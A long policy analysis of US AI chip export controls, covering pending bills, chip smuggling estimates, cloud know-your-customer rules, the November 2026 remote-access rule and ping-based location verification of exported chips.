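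Banks's newer bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would actually deny chips to rivals. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it would forbid the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, much as it can review large arms sales. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

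An 18-month ban could suit supporters of either a fixed or a sliding line. If Congress extends the ban when it expires, China never gets Blackwell. If Congress lets it lapse, the result could be close to what Trump described, a sale once the chip is no longer the most advanced.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The United States would give its partners 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. An earlier text would have banned servicing the restricted machines, but the version negotiated since would instead require companies to get American permission. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so controlling servicing gives a government some power over equipment China has already bought.

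A third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some means of tracking exported chips.

All three are now candidates for inclusion in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Supporters like to attach difficult measures to this bill because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century and members are reluctant to vote down the whole package. Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate text in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

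Opponents then appealed to the administration and the negotiators. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to remove or soften the provisions. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in a column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), that the provisions would harm the American chip industry. But Parks (2026), in *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*, reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "ironclad" export controls in the final text.

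Scott's support was the last approval the three bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. Scott gave his support on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. At the hearing, Banks reminded Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill. He asked why Huang now said he supported it, but Huang did not recall saying so.

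The MATCH Act's place in the defence bill is the least secure. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has said that the act is too broad and may have to wait until next year if Congress can't amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). Congress hopes to pass the defence bill before the end of the year. Until the president signs it, BIS can keep licensing H200s and could choose to license Blackwells.

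### How many chips get through

The most common objection to denial is that the chips reach China anyway. Nobody in the argument disputes that some do, but they disagree about how many. Huang conceded to Scott that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. In his prepared statement, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, Huang denies that Nvidia knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them.

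Investigators can count only the cases that leave records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually inside much larger contracts and through companies without credentials. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

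At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips. Adding the 56 purchases brings the total to about 500, less than 2% of the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations in a hundred days. Kondi warns that the true volume is almost certainly larger, because the records cover short periods and the study counts only chips named in a document.

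The largest figure in the study is the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, imported into Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Kondi found owners behind the company who may have ties to China. At $30,000 a chip, $4.6 billion would buy about 150,000 chips, enough for five such runs at once, though much of the money would have gone on other hardware. Ownership records can show who might control the machines, but they don't show that any of them went to China.

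In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers probably took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They drew on press reports and allowed for undetected cases. The median would supply nearly five runs of 29,000 chips if one buyer could gather all the chips in one place, but the low estimate would not supply even one. Epoch AI has since modelled a longer period, up to the end of 2025, and counted computing power instead of chips. It estimates several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, with an upper end above a million.

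Even the upper estimates of smuggled chips are a small part of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, but they are a much larger part of what China has, which is the comparison that matters for the controls. The range is wide enough that someone who believes the low figures can say enforcement mostly works, while someone who believes the high ones can say the controls mainly raise chip prices and enrich smugglers.

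Supporters of denial see smuggling as a reason to enforce the rules better. BIS has begun to act against smuggling routes. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian companies in November. Nash also describes documents showing that the administration had itself approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Smuggled chips cost more, come without the maker's support and are hard to assemble into one large cluster without attracting attention. Controls can therefore slow a large training run even when they fail to stop small purchases. This argument is weaker for inference, because a buyer can run many models well on a few chips in each of a hundred places.

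### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

If the controls work, Chinese models should trail American ones by more than they otherwise would. Epoch AI compared when models from each country reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. It found in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, based on ratings from users who vote between two anonymous answers. The two results are compatible, because a model can be months behind on hard tasks and still write answers that people like almost as much.

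Neither figure shows what the gap would have been without controls. American developers were ahead before October 2022, and they had more money and a larger home market for AI. Other factors make the gap smaller than it would otherwise be. Chinese companies legally bought A800s and H800s for a year, then H20s, and they rent chips abroad. They can also train on the answers of American models, called distillation, which lets them benefit from American compute without owning it. A steady gap of seven months could mean that the controls are holding back developers who would otherwise have caught up, or that the controls do very little and the gap comes from these other differences.

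Both sides cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence. In 2024 it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, at a reported cost of under $6 million for the final run, and came close to the best American models. Critics concluded that a shortage of chips had not stopped Chinese engineers and may have made them more inventive. Supporters answered that Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek had succeeded with chips that the first version of the controls failed to block. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that year that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. His remark is fairly good evidence that the controls hindered one capable company, but it doesn't show how many months of delay they caused.

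Timing also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Data-centre chips last for years, so a Chinese developer could keep training on hardware bought before a rule changed. The rules have also changed almost every year since, often before finished models could show the effects of the last change. In addition, a chip shortage may do more to limit how many copies of a model a country can run, and under the economic argument for denial, that could be the larger effect. The lag in test scores does not capture it, because the tests compare single models.

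### Chinese chips and lost sales

A different objection is that denial gives China a reason to make its own chips and gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Members of the Trump administration have used this argument to defend sales. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Revenue from China would also pay for Nvidia's research, and each H200 chip Nvidia sold there would take a sale from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

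Supporters of the controls reply that China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its industrial plan in 2015, long before the controls on AI chips. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. If Beijing intends to replace American chips anyway, selling them does little to keep Chinese developers dependent and gives those developers more compute in the years they need it most. But smuggling is profitable only because many Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. The state and the companies seem to want different things, and how much extra Huawei sells because of the controls depends on which prevails.

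Supporters also want to restrict chipmaking equipment, because a ban on chips alone works only until the rival can make good ones. ASML has never been allowed to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, but Chinese factories have made fairly advanced chips with its older models by exposing each layer several times, which is slow and wastes many chips. The MATCH Act would tighten the limits on such equipment, so it fits a long period of denial better than the AI Overwatch Act does by itself. It would weaken the objection about Chinese chipmaking if it worked, but if it failed, China would have paid for a complete supply chain of its own and the United States would have less to withhold in the future.

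The companies that would lose sales are easier to identify. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the October version put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, and the company expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It has stopped selling H200s there even under licence, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. A new ban on Blackwell would therefore take away almost none of Nvidia's current sales, but it could prevent large future sales if Trump would otherwise allow Blackwell exports.

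Foreign governments object to who decides on the controls as well as to their cost. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to spend two days in Washington in the second week of December arguing against the bill. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, says allies should agree on such controls together. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that officials in Beijing have denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains.

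American supporters reply that controls on one country's companies achieve little if a competitor abroad fills the order. They are right, which is why the Dutch objection matters. The machines China most needs come from the Dutch company ASML, and if the Dutch government resents American pressure, it may license exports generously wherever the law gives it a choice. Controls also give China less reason to cooperate on AI safety, which matters more to supporters who want a lead for the sake of safety than to those who want to win.

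## The case for checking who rents computing power

A company that cannot legally buy advanced chips can often rent them in a data centre abroad. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require cloud providers to check who is renting, much as banks must check a customer before opening an account.

Two groups support know-your-customer (KYC) rules. One wanted to catch criminals who rent servers, and later to let the government see large training runs. The other wanted export controls to cover rented chips as well as sold ones. They would apply the rules to different customers and above different amounts of compute.

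### Hackers first, then training runs

President Trump signed the first American order on the subject, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021 to address hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace the account. The order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. It also let the department restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or by customers in entire countries.

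Microsoft brought customer checks into AI policy in May 2023 with *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to run them in licensed data centres, whose operators would have to know their customers. Microsoft is a large cloud provider, so the duty would apply to its own business. But it already knows its biggest customers well, and complying would cost a small competitor relatively more.

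Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a fuller scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would have to check only customers whose use of compute exceeded an adjustable threshold, so firms renting a few servers would be exempt. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would get early warning of sudden advances in AI. Egan and Heim also saw KYC as a more precise export control. A government can't easily take back a chip once a company has sold it, but a provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and can end the service at any time.

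BIS published a draft rule in January 2024 that combined the 2021 order with President Biden's order on AI. The rule would have required American providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS took comments until the end of April but had issued no final rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which had asked for the training reports, but left his own 2021 order in place. BIS eventually regulated remote access in November 2026, using export-control law instead.

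### Renting what China cannot buy

In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Shanghai company could therefore use H100s in Tokyo without a licence, even though a seller needed one to ship H100s to Shanghai.

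Chinese companies have rented computing power on a large scale. Four advocates and analysts urged the Senate to act in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). They cited a Barron's report that the Chinese company Tencent had secured 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. If these were all B200s, they would have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 85 days.

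In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the main bill, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cites reports that China could remotely use the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips in 2026, which would raise its access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. The remote capacity is similar in scale to Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China up to the end of 2025.

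The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill introduced by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would add remote access to the law that governs export controls, so that BIS could require a licence for it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 to 0. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's bill tracker page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

Members of the majority had quite different complaints. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Lawler argued that the Chinese Communist Party was using the cloud to get round the controls. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, mostly blamed Trump, who had withdrawn Biden's chip rules without replacing them. Amo wanted to use the vote to tell Trump to do more.

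The bill gives BIS a power but leaves the agency to write the rules, and it contains no KYC duty. But a provider can't obey a licensing rule without knowing which customers it covers, so some form of check would follow. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a foreign-policy advocacy group, lists KYC by cloud providers among the measures needed to close the gap.

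The letter to the Senate says the bill "does not create new export restrictions". This is literally correct, since no customer would lose access on the day it became law. But BIS has long held that its rules do not cover cloud services, so the first licence requirement it wrote under the new power would feel like a new restriction to the affected companies.

### Two bills with the same name

The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, is much narrower than the House bill. Its sponsors are two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

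| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export law | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and subsidiaries of companies based there |
| Services | Any network connection, including the internet | Rented computing infrastructure |
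| What Commerce must find | The use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | The use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Senate bill also gives examples of the risks, including training AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, attacks computer systems automatically, or evades human control through deception. Another example is surveillance designed to undermine human rights.

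Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who cosponsored the House bill, told the House that it covered users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and then listed nearly the same dangers. The text the House was voting on mentions neither those four countries nor the dangers, and it would let Commerce regulate a user from Canada. Baumgartner and his colleagues did agree on substance, since they agreed on a text, but at least one of them described a narrower bill than the one they passed.

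IAPS thinks the Senate bill covers too few kinds of cloud service. NIST, the US standards agency, divides cloud computing into three kinds. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the machines and supplies tools, and the customer brings its own program or data. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished product, such as a chatbot.

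The Senate bill covers only infrastructure. It would apply to a Chinese laboratory that rented bare machines to train a model, but not if the same laboratory uploaded its data to a managed training service running on identical chips. IAPS would therefore add platforms to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. It would still limit the bill to listed items, because export law also covers many ordinary products.

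The House wording appears to cover finished software too. IAPS points out that this could let BIS decide which foreigners may use American AI models, a much larger power than controlling chips. The Commerce Secretary has already tried something similar, in a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence to transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere, and Anthropic shut off access. IAPS finds it unclear whether existing law lets Commerce control use over the internet this way. It suggests that Congress could use the bill to define what BIS may control, and does not conclude that the bill must leave software out.

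The Senate has been slow to act on either text. As of June 2026, two bill trackers, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* and WTFVote's page of the same name, listed no step beyond referral to the Banking Committee. That month Lawler offered the House text again as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), apparently to get it into the annual defence bill. In mid-November, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) still described that text only as having passed the House.

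### The rule of November 2026

BIS went ahead without a new law. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export or transfer an advanced chip if the seller knows that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement applies to moving the chip, so BIS could restrict rental without fully abandoning its 2009 opinion.

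"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure used in the limits on chip sales. That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The threshold is far below what frontier training needs, so it will cover companies that rent chips to serve finished models or to train smaller ones. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

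John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). Supporters of the bills still have reasons to want a statute. A chip that stays in Virginia is never exported, so the rule does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting it. Both bills would let BIS stop such rentals. A later administration could also withdraw the rule, as the Trump administration did with Biden's rule.

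### One order, step by step

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 29,000 H100s in Malaysia from an American provider for 100 days. How would a customer check apply to this order?

The provider first checks the customer's identity. Under the 2024 draft, it would have collected the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and then verified who the customer was. A front company with an office in Singapore, for example, can pass this check without lying, because both the company and the office exist.

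The provider then looks for the **beneficial owner**, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The draft defined this as anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. The November rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and BIS expects data centres to examine direct and indirect ownership, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). This is probably the weakest stage: Kondi searched company registers and could not determine whether Megaspeed's owners had ties to China, and a provider's sales staff are unlikely to do better in a week.

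The **amount of compute** is easier to establish, because the provider bills for it. At peak speed, the order would come to:

29,000 chips × 8.64 million seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

At 40% of peak the total is about 10^26 operations. If the law sets its threshold at 10^26 and requires providers to assume peak speed, it covers any order of more than about 11,700 H100s for 100 days, although an order of that size would realistically yield only 4 × 10^25. If it requires them to assume 40%, an unusually efficient customer could exceed the threshold undetected. The November rule avoids this problem by counting the capacity of the chips, regardless of how long they are rented.

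If the order is large enough, the provider reports it to the government. The 2024 draft would have required a report within 15 days of a covered training run. In June 2026, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting puts little burden on honest providers, but a provider that profits from a suspicious customer has no reason to report that customer.

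The last step is **refusal**, where the two sources of KYC differ most. Someone who mainly wants visibility may accept the provider filing the report and starting the job, but under an export control the order can't go ahead without a licence. Providers can also act later than chip sellers can. If a customer's true owner is discovered on day 40 of a 100-day training run, the provider can cut off access and prevent the remaining 60 days of training.

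### What the provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, examines how much a provider could learn without reading its customers' data. They argue that providers already hold most of the information needed to tell how much compute a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference (running a trained model for users). Bills and usage records show the amount of compute. To distinguish training from inference, a provider can look at patterns in power use and in the traffic between machines. Thousands of chips training one model exchange results constantly and in a regular rhythm, while chips running inference work in small groups and their load rises and falls with demand.

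These signs do not reveal the purpose of a model. A run that teaches a model to write computer code could look much like one that teaches it to find security flaws. The provider usually can't see the training data, the program or the finished model, because contracts and encryption keep them private. It sees least when it rents out bare machines and more on a managed platform, where its own software runs the training. If a reseller stands between the provider and the user, the provider may not know whose job it is running.

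Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are better for identifying who is running a large job than for determining whether the job is dangerous. They suit export controls on named countries, which depend on the customer's identity. Assessing what a model can do would still require testing the model itself, and officials could use a KYC report only to learn whom to ask.

### Privacy, cost and ways round the check

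The privacy objection is that providers would collect identity documents from many innocent customers and keep them where thieves or officials could misuse them. Even a rule about foreigners affects citizens, because providers have to ask every customer whether they are foreign. Start-ups may also not want a competitor to study their training runs on the government's behalf, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI as well as rent out chips.

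Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. No private individual rents 29,000 chips, and a company that does has already given the provider its name and bank details. This is a good answer for Egan and Heim's scheme, but not for the 2021 order. A hacker needs only a few servers, so a KYC rule meant to catch hackers has to cover small accounts, and the people who hold them would lose privacy. The Senate bill would require Commerce to publish a report within a year on how to maximise privacy and minimise compliance costs for companies that apply for licences.

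The threshold also determines most of the cost. Checking a few dozen very large customers costs little compared with what they pay, while checking millions of small ones would require new systems and slow down every sale.

Customers could also move to foreign providers. The 2024 draft would have bound only American companies and their resellers, so a customer who wanted to avoid the checks could have gone to an independent company in Tokyo. Export law covers more, because it applies to American chips wherever they are. *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says that BIS could bring cases against foreign companies under the House bill. The November rule also requires new licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. The main threat against a foreign provider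 is losing access to new American chips. That should deter a company that wants Nvidia's next product, but it would have little effect on one that is content with Huawei's.

A customer could instead split a large order. Under the November rule, 39 separate data centres could each supply 750 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold, for a total of more than 29,000. BIS anticipated part of this and counts data centres together if a network links them to work as a unified whole. Chips in an ordinary training run need fast links, so keeping the sites separate makes them much less useful for training, though methods of training over slower connections are improving. Inference is easy to divide among separate sites, so the rule could miss much of it.

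No single provider can solve the problem of one owner splitting an order among accounts under different names. If all providers reported to one office, its staff could notice that five customers had the same owner. This supports mandatory reports, which neither version of the Remote Access Security Act requires.

### What a law about foreigners reveals at home

Suppose an American start-up rents 29,000 H100s in Virginia and uses 10^26 operations to train a model. The provider would not have to tell anyone under the 2024 draft, the November rule or either bill. These measures cover only foreign customers, partly because of the laws involved. The 2021 order rests on emergency powers against threats from abroad, and export law deals with foreign access to American goods. A check on domestic customers would need a different legal basis, most likely a new statute.

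The Senate bill lists AI that escapes human control through deception as a serious risk, which is the central fear of many people who want oversight of American laboratories. But the bill would let Commerce act only when a user from one of the four countries is training the model, so an American company could train the same model on the same chips without coming under the bill.

Someone who wants visibility into domestic customers would still gain a little. Providers would hire the staff and build the systems to verify owners and measure large jobs, so Congress could later extend the duty to domestic customers at a lower cost. Officials would also learn about some foreign training runs that they now miss. Three of the four people who signed the letter to the Senate lead groups that campaign on the risks of advanced AI more generally, yet the letter's case is entirely about foreign adversaries.

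A domestic KYC rule would be most useful if developers also reported their training compute, because officials could then compare the developer's figure with the provider's. A large gap would give them reason to ask questions, and a provider's report with no matching one from a developer would expose an undeclared run. This check would still miss companies such as Google that train on their own chips, because they have no outside provider to report them.

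## The case for verifying where chips are

Export licences cover the sale of a chip and customer checks cover whoever rents it, but neither shows whether, a year later, the chip is still where the seller delivered it. Supporters of location verification want a check after the sale, so that officials can learn that a chip is missing while there is still some chance of finding it.

BIS currently has no reliable way to verify where chips are, as Tao Burga, of the think tank Institute for Progress, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described this chain to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Most of the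 chain is outside the United States, where American police can do little. BIS looks for diversion in trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign sites. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older commercial method, in which employees watched a production run and followed every sealed crate to its destination, but nobody could afford to do that for millions of chips.

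Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads, by flagging chips that are in the wrong place, and to make smuggling more expensive, because smugglers would have to pay to defeat the checks. The extra expense would deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much.

Some supporters also hope that location checks would let the United States export more chips. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that BIS must now choose between restricting sales broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, and approving more sales knowing that many chips will be diverted. With location checks, it argues, BIS could approve the sales and look for the missing chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* similarly argues that checks could reduce the need for bans on whole countries. The policy can therefore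 appeal both to people who want to sell more chips to Malaysia and to people who want fewer chips to reach China.

### Locating a chip without controlling it

A chip can prove its location without letting others switch it off. It only has to respond to a query, while a controllable chip must also carry out commands or stop working when some condition isn't met. IAPS says the methods it studied would let an owner make a claim about a chip's rough location that others could verify, but would not let a government monitor chips on its own initiative.

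Manufacturers do sometimes combine the two functions. Many printer cartridges work only in printers sold in the same region, and IAPS mentions that regulators could one day "region-lock" AI chips in a similar way. That would require extra mechanisms on the chip. A location check would supply the information such a lock needs, which is one reason people fear that tracking will lead to remote shutdown.

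### Turning a delay into a distance

The method that IAPS and CSET both favour is ping-based verification, which times a message to the chip and back. It has three steps.

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.

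No signal can exceed a certain speed, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance from the server to the chip, v the speed of the signal and t the time for the round trip. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. In optical fibre a signal travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

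The real distance is usually shorter than the limit because cables don't run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip takes time to sign. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit.

A cheating owner can add delay but can't remove it. Holding a reply back for 5 milliseconds makes the chip look as if it could be 500 km farther away. To make it look nearer, the owner would have to send the signed reply before the challenge arrived, and the random number prevents that. This suits export controls well, because an owner has to show that a chip is close to a permitted place, and making it look farther away only attracts attention.

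If a chip's owner says it is in Tokyo, a server there can check that it isn't in China by timing its reply. The nearest Chinese territory is about 1,100 km away, and a reply over fibre within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km. A radio link through the air is faster, at nearly 300 km a millisecond, so ruling out China for an owner with such a link would require a reply within about 7 milliseconds. A circle of 1,000 km around Tokyo also includes a strip of Russia's Pacific coast, where American chips may not go either. To exclude that too, the server's operator would need a shorter delay or a second server somewhere else. IAPS uses Japan and China for its own case study, based on measured internet delays.

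The check would be easier in some other places and harder in others. A server in Singapore could check the 29,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre from the earlier example. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply within 19 milliseconds would show that the chips were outside China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would have to receive the reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, so the server would have to be close to the data centre and well connected to it.

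IAPS therefore separates showing that a chip is outside a few listed countries from finding a chip that could be anywhere. The first task needs only a rough limit on the chip's location, and IAPS thinks this capability is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The second needs many well-placed servers and raises security problems that researchers have not solved. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km. CSET's figure is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to a signal round trip of about a third of a millisecond.

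### Keys, fingerprints and silent chips

The delay sets a maximum distance to whatever holds the secret key, which might not be the chip. If someone with physical access to a chip extracted its key, another computer in a permitted country could answer in the chip's place, and the server would measure the distance to that computer instead.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 paper, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its hardware instead of a stored key. (GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual name for the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes.) In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised chips it had measured before with an accuracy of up to 100%. This is promising, but 100% was the best result, and two chips are much more likely to look alike among a million than among a handful. Tee and Happel don't claim to have a system that a regulator could use.

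Other attacks depend on how a server converts delays into distances. If the calculation uses the fastest signal speed that physics allows, the circle in which the chip could be is large. Allowing for the usual congestion of the public internet gives a smaller, more useful circle, but an owner with an unusually fast private connection could make a chip outside the circle appear to be inside it. IAPS concludes that capable adversaries could still deceive a delay-based system, but thinks that adding a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries.

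That exception is large, since the Chinese state is the adversary American lawmakers worry about most. But the known smugglers are mainly traders and front companies trying to profit from resale. A check that takes time and specialist skill to defeat could ruin many of their deals, even if a government laboratory could beat it. It would do less against a state-backed developer that wanted to assemble one large cluster and could prepare for years.

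A smuggler could also disconnect a chip. The server would then get no reply, which IAPS would treat as grounds for suspicion. But chips also stop replying when they break, when their owners put them in storage or when a technician changes a firewall. Suppose a million exported chips are subject to checks, smugglers have taken and disconnected 1% of them, and another 2% fail to reply for innocent reasons. Officials would have to account for 30,000 chips that didn't reply, and 20,000 of those would be false alarms.

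IAPS suggests that regulators would probably prefer to monitor groups of chips, such as all those that went to one buyer or through one shipping company. If five hundred chips from one reseller stopped responding in the same week, they would stand out among scattered failures. Someone would still have to investigate, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. Pings clearly can't, because people still have to seize servers and question resellers, but they can help a small staff choose where to look.

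### What CSET compared

The fullest comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They examined five kinds of method: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and pings. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

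| Method | How officials would learn a chip's location | CSET's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and examines the chips | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips for examination | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tools | The owner's software keeps track of its machines | Not secure enough |
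| Satellite positioning (GPS) | The chip calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it | Not secure enough |
| Network mapping | The networks around the chip indicate where it is | Not secure enough |
| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Meets all four criteria |

Some of the methods that failed on security also failed on verifiability or accuracy, but accuracy alone would have led to a different choice. IAPS says GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, and mapping by nearby radio signals to within about 50 to 500 metres in most cities, both far more accurate than any ping. But GPS signals are easy to fake and often don't reach the inside of a data centre. For export controls, an approximate location that is hard to fake is more useful than a precise one that the chip's owner could have faked.

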